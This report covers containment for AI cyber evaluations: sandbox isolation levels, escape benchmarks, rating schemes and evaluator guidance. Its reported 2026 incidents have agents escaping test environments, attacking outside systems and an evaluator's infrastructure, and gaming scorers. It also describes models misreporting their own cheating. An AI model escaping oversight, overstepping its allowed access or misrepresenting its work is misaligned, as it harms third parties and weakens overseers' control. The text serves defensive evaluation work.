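# Standards and guidance for safely running AI cyber evaluations

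## What a cyber evaluation is and why it must be contained

A cyber evaluation is a test of how well an AI model can find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The evaluator connects the model to tools such as a command line, points it at a practice target, and measures how far it gets. A model that chooses its own actions over many steps in this way is called an agent. AI companies run cyber evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and governments run them to learn how much help a model could give an attacker.

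These tests carried little risk while the models were bad at them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. AISI measures progress by the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that two models released that spring beat the trend. Evaluators now give attack tools and instructions to attack to a system that may be able to break out of the test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and AISI disclosed tests, some of them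 run by the security company Irregular, in which agents had reached real systems outside the exercise.

### How a run works

The documentation for *Inspect*, an open-source evaluation framework from UK AISI and Meridian Labs, includes a small example task. The evaluator first writes a task prompt, in this case telling the model that it is a player in a hacking exercise and instructing it to explore a system and find a flag, a hidden string that proves a successful break-in. The prompt can also state the scope, meaning which systems the agent may access and which actions it may take. OpenAI (2026), whose model took part in a harder AISI test in July 2026, later explained that the prompt for that test identified the simulated networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not.

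A model can only produce text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, turns its text into actions, records them and enforces limits. When the model issues a command, the harness runs it inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep commands from affecting other systems. The harness then returns the output to the model, which issues its next command. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. One version of the Inspect example allows three submissions and thirty messages. Evaluators can also cap time, cost and tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

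The target is usually one or more deliberately vulnerable machines inside the same closed environment. At the end, a scorer compares the submitted flag with the correct one. The harness also keeps a transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Someone needs to read it, because a correct flag does not prove that the agent found it in the intended way. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its index of posts.

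In Inspect, the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this as a security feature, since nothing happens inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. However, the sandbox confines only what runs inside it. UK AISI's Inspect guide, *Sandboxing*, says that a web-search tool running in the harness still reaches the internet after the evaluator has switched off the sandbox's network.

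### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most cyber evaluations take one of two forms. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must break into a practice system to find a hidden string, called the flag. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or exploiting a faulty website, and the score is the share of attempts that end with the right flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

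A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines built to be attacked. It tests whether an agent can chain many steps together, as a real intruder must. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Evaluators can measure partial progress by counting the steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. Ranges need many more tokens than single tasks. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the narrow tasks it uses to track trends, and found that performance would probably still improve with more.

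Both forms are easier than real attacks. AISI's ranges had no active defenders in these tests, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model could attack a well-defended company. This gives evaluators a reason to make the tests more realistic, but doing so creates problems.

### Realism against isolation

Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, and they add classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. If an evaluator leaves these safeguards on, a low score could mean that the model could not do the task, that it refused, or that a filter stopped it. In reduced-safeguard testing, the evaluator therefore weakens refusals or switches filters off to measure the underlying capability. But those safeguards would also have stopped some harmful actions against real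 systems.

After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI tested how prone a model was to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This comparison mainly concerns instructions and tooling, so it is only indirect evidence about the filters. Still, it suggests that the stripped-down setup evaluators prefer for measurement is far more dangerous than the product customers use.

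Internet access poses the same dilemma. Human attackers download tools and look things up, and an agent without a connection may fail because it lacks a program that anyone could download in a minute. For this reason, UK AISI allowed open internet access in its July test. It also turned the classifiers off. But internet access also lets an agent reach third parties. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concedes that the institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

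Easy tasks no longer distinguish between the strongest models, so evaluators build harder ones. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules to solve them.

*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought it obvious that the models should never have had open internet access, while others asked why anyone was surprised that agents told to hack had hacked. AISI's approach is to keep some access, but control it finely and require evaluators to justify it each time. This seems reasonable, since an agent can download tools without access to the whole internet. Narrow access lowers the risk but does not remove it, as agents got out of OpenAI's test environment even though it limited them to installing software packages through an internal server.

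### The basic controls

Since any one barrier can fail, evaluators combine several controls.

| Control | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Host isolation | A container or virtual machine separates the agent's commands from the computer underneath and from everything else on it. |
| Egress control | Network rules limit what traffic may leave the test environment, and for where. |
| Allowlist | The evaluator lists the permitted destinations, and the network blocks all others. |
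| Gateway | All permitted traffic passes through a single point that checks and records it. |
| Short-lived credentials | The agent's passwords and keys expire soon after the task needs them, so a leaked one quickly becomes useless. |
| Logging | The harness and the network keep records from which investigators can reconstruct a run. |
| Real-time monitoring | A person or a program watches the agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks those outside the scope. |
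| Canary | A planted file, credential or address raises an alarm when an agent touches it. |
| Kill switch | An automatic or human-operated mechanism stops the agent and cuts off its access. |

A virtual machine is generally harder to escape than a container because it runs its own operating system core, whereas a container shares the host's. AISI's toolkit offers virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Isolating one machine may not be enough, though, because an agent can have access to several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 made this point and asked for more work on revoking an agent's credentials.

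Staff can't use a kill switch to stop a problem until something alerts them to it. In AISI's July test, staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had general security monitoring but no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

Much of the table also appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is these agencies' term for what other bodies call advanced AI. They advise designing the controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so an untested setting gives very little assurance.

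### Three ways a test can go wrong

Sometimes the agent breaks through a working barrier. In the test that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, the company had restricted network access to package installation, but its models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that enforced the restriction. Evaluators can strengthen the barrier and add further layers, so that one flaw is not enough to give the agent internet access.

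In other cases the barrier was never there. Irregular meant to isolate its capture-the-flag tests and told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Such mistakes are easy to make. In Inspect, for example, the automatically generated Docker configuration turns the network off, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely, and Docker then allows outbound internet access unless the evaluator adds the restriction again. A stronger sandbox would not prevent this kind of mistake, so someone has to check before the run that the sandbox is actually closed.

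An agent can also go outside the scope through access that the evaluator granted on purpose. AISI's agents used the open internet connection they had been given, without escaping their sandbox, and in 10 of 122 runs they took actions against real people and organisations. The prompt included no rules on how they could use the internet. Clearer instructions may help, but they work only if the agent follows them, so evaluators also need to narrow the agent's access and use monitoring that can recognise forbidden uses of a permitted channel.

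The three failures are evidence of different things. An agent that defeats a sound barrier has shown skill, while a missing barrier is mostly evidence about the evaluator. Misuse of access that an agent legitimately holds raises a question about the agent's conduct, and AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world. Any of these faults may be discovered before an agent does damage. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to prepare for near misses too, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not.

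### Tools, practices, guidance, standards and laws

The documents on containment differ in what they require people to do. A tool, such as AISI's sandboxing toolkit, makes a control available, but its users can still configure it badly. An organisation's own practice binds its staff. OpenAI, for example, now expects those who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company can change that rule at any time, and outsiders mostly cannot check whether staff follow it.

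Government guidance is voluntary advice. Its influence comes from the expertise behind it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The US key practices are guidance of this kind, even though a standards institute helped write them. A formal standard sets requirements that can be checked. For example, an auditor can assess a company against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and issue or withhold a certificate. Following a standard is usually voluntary too, unless a contract or law requires it.

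A law binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Something called a standard can still be a law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the "Australian AI Standards" the Australian government announced in November 2026 would be law, with a regulator and significant penalties, although the government has not yet decided whom they would cover.

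### Timeline, August 2025 to December 2026

None of the documents below is a formal standard or a law in force.

- **7 August 2025:** AISI releases the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit.
- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models left an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- **23 July 2026:** AISI publishes *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, after a meeting of national institutes in Seoul.
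- **Early August 2026:** AISI publishes its incident report. On 4 August OpenAI describes its models' part in that incident and in Irregular's, and adds that Irregular is preparing a white paper on containment.
- **26 August 2026:** OpenAI publishes its full technical report on the Hugging Face incident and sets out new internal rules.
- **1 October 2026:** AISI describes its rebuilt test environment in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*.
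- **12 October 2026:** AISI publishes *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*.
- **16 October 2026:** NIST, NSA and CISA publish their ten key practices.
- **2 November 2026:** NIST publishes the findings of its May workshop, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and names an update of its incident-response guidelines as future work.
- **10 November 2026:** The Australian government announces its plan for binding rules.
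- **Late 2026:** The Australian government's cyber security website publishes *Securing AI testing environments*.

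## Isolation levels in evaluation software and ways to rate a sandbox

Evaluators rarely build their containment from scratch, and many use the sandboxes that come with UK AISI's Inspect framework. AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 because existing sandboxes were too limited. Some, for example, ran Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or a file system. By the release, AISI had already helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxes. Apollo retired its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because of its secure sandboxes, according to AISI. Inspect's defaults matter a good deal because so many organisations use it.

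### The three axes of the Inspect toolkit

The toolkit comes with a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** restricts which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code at all.
- **Host** keeps the agent from escaping to, or damaging, the machine that the sandbox runs on.
- **Network** controls which outside systems the agent can reach, including the internet.

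An evaluator sets each axis separately. A model that only answers written questions about hacking needs little host isolation, because it can't run anything. An agent attacking a cyber range has to run code, so the tooling axis offers little protection and the evaluator must rely on the other two. The toolkit has three plugins for the host axis, which use Docker (the most common container software), Kubernetes (which manages containers across many machines) and Proxmox (which runs full virtual machines).

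UK AISI expects the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical leads to choose the isolation level case by case rather than by formula, with stronger isolation for more capable models and higher stakes. In its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026 as a wider guide to its infrastructure, AISI also tells evaluators to match containment to the risk of the work.

This approach is sensible, but someone has to repeat the judgement whenever the models improve. When the toolkit came out, the institute mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. Defences against models that deliberately attack their sandboxes were still a research topic, and less than a year later OpenAI's models broke out of a test.

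The separate host and network axes also help explain UK AISI's own incident in July 2026. Asking only whether the agents were "sandboxed" would have missed the difference between the two. The institute ran the agents in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out, but all of their unsanctioned actions went out over the network, which was open.

### Hawk's "standard" and "strict" levels

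METR built its evaluation platform, Hawk, on Inspect. Hawk offers two named isolation levels, which METR's *Isolation Levels* describes in detail. A researcher can set the level in the configuration of an eval set, which is a batch of tasks. At both levels, the sandbox starts without internet access and cannot reach other evaluations. The levels differ mainly in who can change that and in what separates the agent from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that takes over a machine's kernel controls everything running on that machine.

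| | Standard | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | By default, unless the people who run the Hawk installation chose strict | When the researcher or the installation's default selects it |
| Who can open the internet | The author of the task | The researcher who launches the eval set |
| Kernel | The sandbox usually shares the machine's kernel | A small virtual machine or a substitute kernel shields the machine's kernel |
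| Privileges | Programs can gain privileges | Programs cannot gain privileges they did not start with |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | Available | Refused without an explicit exception |
| Tests with human participants | Allowed | Refused |

The second row matters most for cyber evaluations. At the standard level, one line in a task's configuration can open the whole internet to the sandbox. A researcher who runs someone else's task therefore gets whatever access its author chose, perhaps without noticing. At the strict level, a task configured for internet access fails at launch if the researcher has granted none.

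Most tasks run at the strict level without changes, but some cannot. METR sometimes has people attempt a task, and they cannot log in at this level. Tasks that generate new test items while running are also incompatible with it. None of the hardened runtimes can give the agent a GPU, so a researcher who needs one must request an exception. The part of the sandbox with the GPU then runs as an ordinary container. Some programs, such as browsers that try to create their own sandbox, start and then fail.

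When Hawk cannot apply one of strict's controls, it refuses the run and reports which setting is at fault. This is a good way to prevent misconfigurations, because the usual danger is that a control fails to switch on without anyone noticing.

A single task in an eval set can only raise the isolation level, but a researcher can set the whole eval set to standard, even where the installation's default is strict. A strict default therefore protects against a researcher forgetting to set the level, but does little to stop one who finds strict isolation inconvenient.

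A researcher can also give a sandbox at Hawk's strict level access to the entire internet with a single asterisk, so AISI's agents could have had the same open connection at that level. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* requires cyber evaluations to use a network that blocks everything by default, unless the work explicitly includes outside systems.

A researcher can instead name the sites that the agent needs. On most installations with a hardened runtime, a proxy outside the sandbox then lets the agent fetch material from those sites but blocks most ways of posting to them. For instance, an agent can copy a project from GitHub but cannot upload changes to it. This rule would have suited AISI's test, in which agents had internet access to download tools and used it to publish on GitHub. An agent could still send data out, because a request to fetch a page can carry data in the address.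 If the researcher grants access to the whole internet, the sandbox usually bypasses the proxy, so requests are not logged either.

Hawk does not yet automatically check a configuration before a cyber evaluation or probe the sandbox for ways out. METR tells researchers to read the generated network rules themselves before a sensitive run and recommends a small trial run. For high-risk work, it suggests that a person approve the agent's tool calls in real time, because isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does there.

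### How well containers hold: SandboxEscapeBench

Hawk's standard level usually relies on ordinary containers, as do many other tools for running agents. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can break out of such containers. Researchers from the University of Oxford and AISI released the paper's benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

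It has 18 scenarios. In each, the agent gets a command line inside a container and instructions to read a flag stored outside it. The designers planted one known type of weakness in each scenario and did not tell the agent which. Four scenarios concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight concern the runtime, which starts and runs each container, and six concern the kernel. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings.

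To test escapes safely, the designers put each container inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. The flag is in the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag and score a success, but it is still shut off from the computer that runs the evaluation.

In the first round, each model had five attempts per scenario, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The large models reliably solved the scenarios at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involved misconfigurations. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any scenario at levels 4 or 5. Overall, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many of them.

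The easy scenarios may be the most relevant to evaluators. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that misconfigurations like these arise easily in evaluation harnesses built for a single purpose. During the benchmark's development, models also found four ways out that its designers had not intended.

Such scores can be hard to interpret. GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5, succeeded in only 27% of attempts. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its token budget in 92% of its failed attempts, and it often produced objections partway through. Some of the drop may therefore reflect refusal, in which case the score understates what the model could do with its safeguards reduced.

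The results were out of date within two months of publication. In follow-up tests that gave several newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five tries. Some of the gain came from the larger token limit, since success rises with the number of tokens. Mythos Preview failed in 14 attempts, and in all of them the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it with a destructive exploit. The public benchmark can therefore no longer be used to measure how much better the next model is, although AISI keeps a private set of scenarios.

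This does not mean that Mythos Preview can escape any container, since every scenario had a planted weakness and nobody was monitoring the agent. The study also did not cover escapes from the virtual machine itself. But evaluators can no longer assume that an agent will overlook a configuration mistake or an unpatched flaw. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it for further restrictions.

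### The agent sandbox taxonomy

SandboxEscapeBench measures the attacker. To compare sandboxes, a developer who writes as georgebuilds published an open rating scheme in March 2026. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* starts from the complaint that "sandboxed" can mean anything from a virtual machine to a folder that the agent cannot write to. The scheme splits a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4:

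- **0, none:** nothing enforces a limit.
- **1, cooperative:** a limit exists, but the agent's programs can ignore it.
- **2, software-enforced:** a separate program enforces the limit. The agent cannot bypass it from inside, though an operator can reconfigure it.
- **3, kernel-enforced:** the operating system's core enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- **4, structural:** hardware enforces the limit, or the thing at risk is simply absent, as when a sandbox has no network device.

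Each layer also gets a score from 0 to 3 for granularity, which runs from no control to separate rules for each resource. The full scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, has tables that assign scores to common mechanisms. Applied to a simple, invented example, an agent in an ordinary Docker container, they give the following strengths:

| Layer | Setting in the example | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
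| 1. Compute isolation | Container that shares the machine's kernel | 2 |
| 2. Resource limits | The machine's kernel caps processor and memory use | 3 |
| 3. File system | The agent sees only its working folder | 2 |
| 4. Network | A setting asks programs to send traffic through a filtering proxy | 1 |
| 5. Credentials | The evaluator passes in only approved keys | 2 |
| 6. Rules on actions | None | – |
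| 7. Logging | The harness records every command | 2 |

The sandbox's "fingerprint" is then 2/3/2/1/2/–/2. The tables give 3 to a sandbox that shows the agent only its working folder, but this layer depends on the container and can't be stronger than it, because an agent that escaped the container could see the rest of the disk. The network gets only a 1 because a program can ignore the proxy setting and connect directly, however good the proxy is.

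The guide uses fixed rules to turn the scores into judgements about seven threats. It counts data theft as addressed if the file system, network and credentials layers all score at least 2, so the example sandbox gets only partial credit. The sandbox also gets only partial credit for preventing escape, because full credit requires a compute isolation score of at least 3. If the evaluator switched to a small virtual machine with its own disk and no network device, the scores for layers 1, 3 and 4 would rise to 4, and the guide would count both threats as addressed.

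Georgebuilds reports scoring 26 products and finding none that covered all seven layers. The suggested remedy is to combine products and take the higher score at each layer. Georgebuilds says the most common setup, a strong virtual machine with an open network and credentials the agent can read, gives a false sense of security. The scoring scheme is a first version awaiting community review.

### Whether a rating would have prevented the 2026 incidents

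TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (2026), an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues for the taxonomy. It claims that OpenAI's July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox, and that the taxonomy now lets people tell a good sandbox from a bad one. The first claim is plausible, but it does not follow that a rating would have prevented the incident or the two others that came to light that summer.

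The article tries to score OpenAI's test environment from public information but mostly fails because OpenAI had not disclosed enough. It estimates a score of 2 for the network layer, since a software proxy controlled the only permitted way out. The taxonomy's rules accept a 2 as sufficient for that layer, so a careful evaluator could have met this requirement with the kind of barrier that failed. The strength scale is still useful because it shows that stronger designs were possible, such as installing the packages beforehand and removing the network connection.

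Irregular's failure was a misconfiguration, so a rating of its intended design would have looked reassuring. The taxonomy is especially vulnerable to this problem because its fingerprints show what a product can do when fully configured, even if the protection is off by default. Reviewers are supposed to flag any gap between the default and full configurations, but the headline score does not include it. According to TechRadar, nearly all published product scores are based on documentation, without hands-on testing.

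*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* includes a small program, ast-probe, that runs inside a sandbox and reports what it can reach. The paper recommends running it regularly to catch configurations that have drifted. If Irregular had run such a check in the real test environment just before the evaluation, it would very likely have found the open connection. Trying to load a single web page would very likely have revealed it too. An evaluator can run either check without adopting a rating scheme.

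AISI's sandbox would probably have scored 4 for compute isolation, because it used virtual machines, and 0 for its network. But AISI already knew that it had opened the sandbox to the internet. A low score might have prompted someone to question that decision, although AISI could equally have accepted the score for the sake of realism. The taxonomy also doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person, and it has no layer for responding to a containment failure, such as a kill switch. TechRadar points out both omissions, and both matter for AISI's incident, which went unnoticed for three days.

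A fixed scale also doesn't account for models getting better at escaping. An ordinary container scores 2 for compute isolation whichever model is inside it, but between SandboxEscapeBench's release and the tests of newer models, the best model went from solving none of the hardest scenarios to solving them all. An evaluator who uses ratings would need to raise the minimum acceptable score as models advance, and test the actual sandbox again before putting each new model in it.

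## General guidance for evaluators and what it says about containment

Sandbox software leaves most of its settings to the evaluator, so an organisation new to this work needs advice on choosing them. General guidance on evaluations offers little such advice. It focuses on making results accurate and comparable, and discusses containment mainly where a leak could spoil a score.

### The international network's best-practice document

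The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), a network of government AI institutes, completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The document gives voluntary advice to third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test other people's models.

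Most cyber evaluations fall outside its scope. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers to an existing set of questions. It excludes tests of agents and tests of safeguards, although the Network notes that many of its practices also suit agents. The steps run as follows:

1. **Define the objective.** The evaluator decides why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure.
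2. **Select the tests.** The evaluator surveys public benchmarks and checks their quality and difficulty, and whether models may already have seen the answers.
3. **Design the protocol and draw out the model's ability.** The evaluator adjusts prompts and settings on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and keeps the rest for the final score.
4. **Write the code.** Each version carries a label, so that others can trace a result to the code that produced it.
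5. **Run the test.** Small trial runs come first, and the evaluator keeps full logs, including the model's interactions with its environment.
6. **Debug.** The evaluator reads transcripts to look for cheating, refusals and faults in the way the model was set up.

Containment appears in the last step, as a remedy for cheating. The Network advises evaluators to disable internet access where it is not essential, to sandbox environments carefully, and to have language models scan transcripts. It does not explain what careful sandboxing involves. According to the glossary, sandboxing reduces security risks for agents that can run code. The document does not cover kill switches, live monitoring, incident handling or notifying outsiders affected by a test.

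These omissions hardly matter for a multiple-choice test, but they matter if a cyber evaluator treats the document as complete. The Network suggests adjusting prompts to reduce refusals when looking for the upper limit of a model's ability, and it asks evaluators to record whether safeguards are on or off and to justify the choice. An evaluator could follow this guidance and switch the safeguards off for a good reason without learning that the sandbox should then be stronger.

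The Network's earlier work had the same emphasis. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which members agreed, none of them about containment. The list includes transcript analysis, but as a way to find problems with the results. After the July meeting in Seoul, members planned further guidance focusing particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance would be the obvious place for advice on containment.

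### NIST AI 800-2

The Network refers readers to other documents for guidance on sandbox configuration, including a METR protocol, two academic papers and NIST AI 800-2, on which its own document builds. It describes sandbox configuration as a methodological consideration, alongside agent reliability.

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is a draft by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The practices are voluntary and preliminary, and are meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems for developers, customers or third parties. Unlike the Network's document, the draft covers agents.

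CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says the aim is to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft has sections on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, on implementing and running evaluations, and on analysing and reporting results. Sandbox settings would belong in the section on running evaluations, but the announcement does not mention containment or security. NIST addressed security more directly in October 2026, in the key practices it wrote with NSA and CISA.

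### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, has published a good deal on related subjects, but none of the ten issue briefs listed in its *Publications* from February 2025 to July 2026 refers to containing evaluations in its title. The closest is "Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents", from June 2026.

Two other publications, both from the Frontier Model Forum, cover related topics. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) concerns how companies' safety frameworks should handle offensive cyber risk, including which safeguards are sufficient. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* does discuss containment, but only in the sense of limiting the harm after someone has identified an incident. An evaluator could use that advice once a test has gone wrong, but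 it does not explain how to build the test.

### How agents cheat, and how often

CAISI's work on cheating gives more practical advice on isolation, although it was also meant to protect scores. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They divided it into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

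CAISI searched its old transcripts for both and found these rates of successful cheating:

| Benchmark | What the agent should do | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Solve capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a known software flaw | Crashed the target server without using the flaw | 4.8% |
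| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |

These figures are lower bounds because the search could have missed cases. The Cybench figure is based on four cases, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its older model o3. CVE-Bench's rate is higher partly because several of its 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found.

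All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks. CAISI reports that none guessed correctly.

AISI's figures from July 2026 are much higher than CAISI's from eight months earlier. AISI's automated monitor looked for attempted cheating in 475 runs per model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes. AISI's definition also includes any out-of-scope action taken as a shortcut to the goal. Attempts are the more useful measure for containment, because an agent can harm someone else's system without getting the flag.

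AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and suggests that the details of a model's training matter more. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a model's skill how likely it is to act outside the evaluation's scope, though a skilled model can do more damage when it does.

### How transcript review works

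People can't read every transcript of a long agent run, and spot checks are likely to miss rare behaviour, so CAISI has language models read the transcripts first. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how it built this system.

The reviewing model gets the transcript, a list of behaviours to look for, and examples of what does and does not count. CAISI found that the model also needs to be told whether the agent succeeded and what the intended solution was. Without the solution, reviewers often misclassified legitimate work on capture-the-flag tasks as cheating, because flags can be hidden in many ways.

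CAISI deliberately began with reviewer models that flagged too much, including an early version that flagged every internet search. Staff checked the flagged passages, which the models identified by message number, and used the results to refine the criteria. Several models review each transcript independently, and CAISI combines their scores. Disagreement between the models may mean that a rule is unclear. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported.

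Clear rules in the task prompt make this review easier. In its old CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI told agents not to look up more details about the vulnerability, but did not make clear whether they could download the target's source code, which a human researcher would often do. The new prompt allows the download and forbids looking up analyses or ready-made exploits. CAISI advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others. Better prompts also reduced false alarms from the reviewers.

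AISI tried asking models whether they had cheated and found the answers unreliable. Models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Reviewers therefore have to examine the actions themselves.

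CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts so that others can check their results. Sharing transcripts of cyber evaluations needs some care because they may contain a working attack. AISI notes that Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive cyber material.

### Protecting the score and outsiders

CAISI found that agents used the internet most often to install software. In cyber tasks they also consulted documentation and a mathematical database useful for breaking codes. CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. Its cyber evaluations allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

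This policy was meant to stop agents from finding answers, but it also limits whom they can harm, because an agent that can't reach a website to look up a walkthrough can't attack that website either. It doesn't fully achieve either. CAISI once found a flag left in a file inside the test environment, where network rules couldn't keep agents from reading it, and OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 through the channel meant for installing packages.

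One AISI evaluation shows how closely the two risks are connected. Staff had misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. The faulty task had already made the score worthless, so only AISI's systems and other people's still needed protection. Without internet access, the model could not have used the outside service.

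Reviewing transcripts helps in a similar way. Staff can see whether the agent earned its flag, and they may also see which systems it touched, so they can warn the owners. But an evaluator who cares only about the score may not look for those systems. When cheating is rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected attempts. This corrects the average score, but someone still needs to notify the owner of any outside server the agent reached.

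An evaluator can correct a score for as long as they keep the transcript, so a review a week after the run is soon enough. To protect outsiders, the evaluator has to run the reviewer live, so that problems are noticed in time to stop the agent. The same technology may serve both purposes, and NIST (2025) sees opportunities to share ideas between transcript analysis and AI systems that supervise other AI systems in use.

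CAISI still accepts full internet access for some tasks to keep them realistic. Advice about getting valid scores isn't enough to decide whether that realism is worth the risk to other people.

### Kimi K3 and an unintended connection

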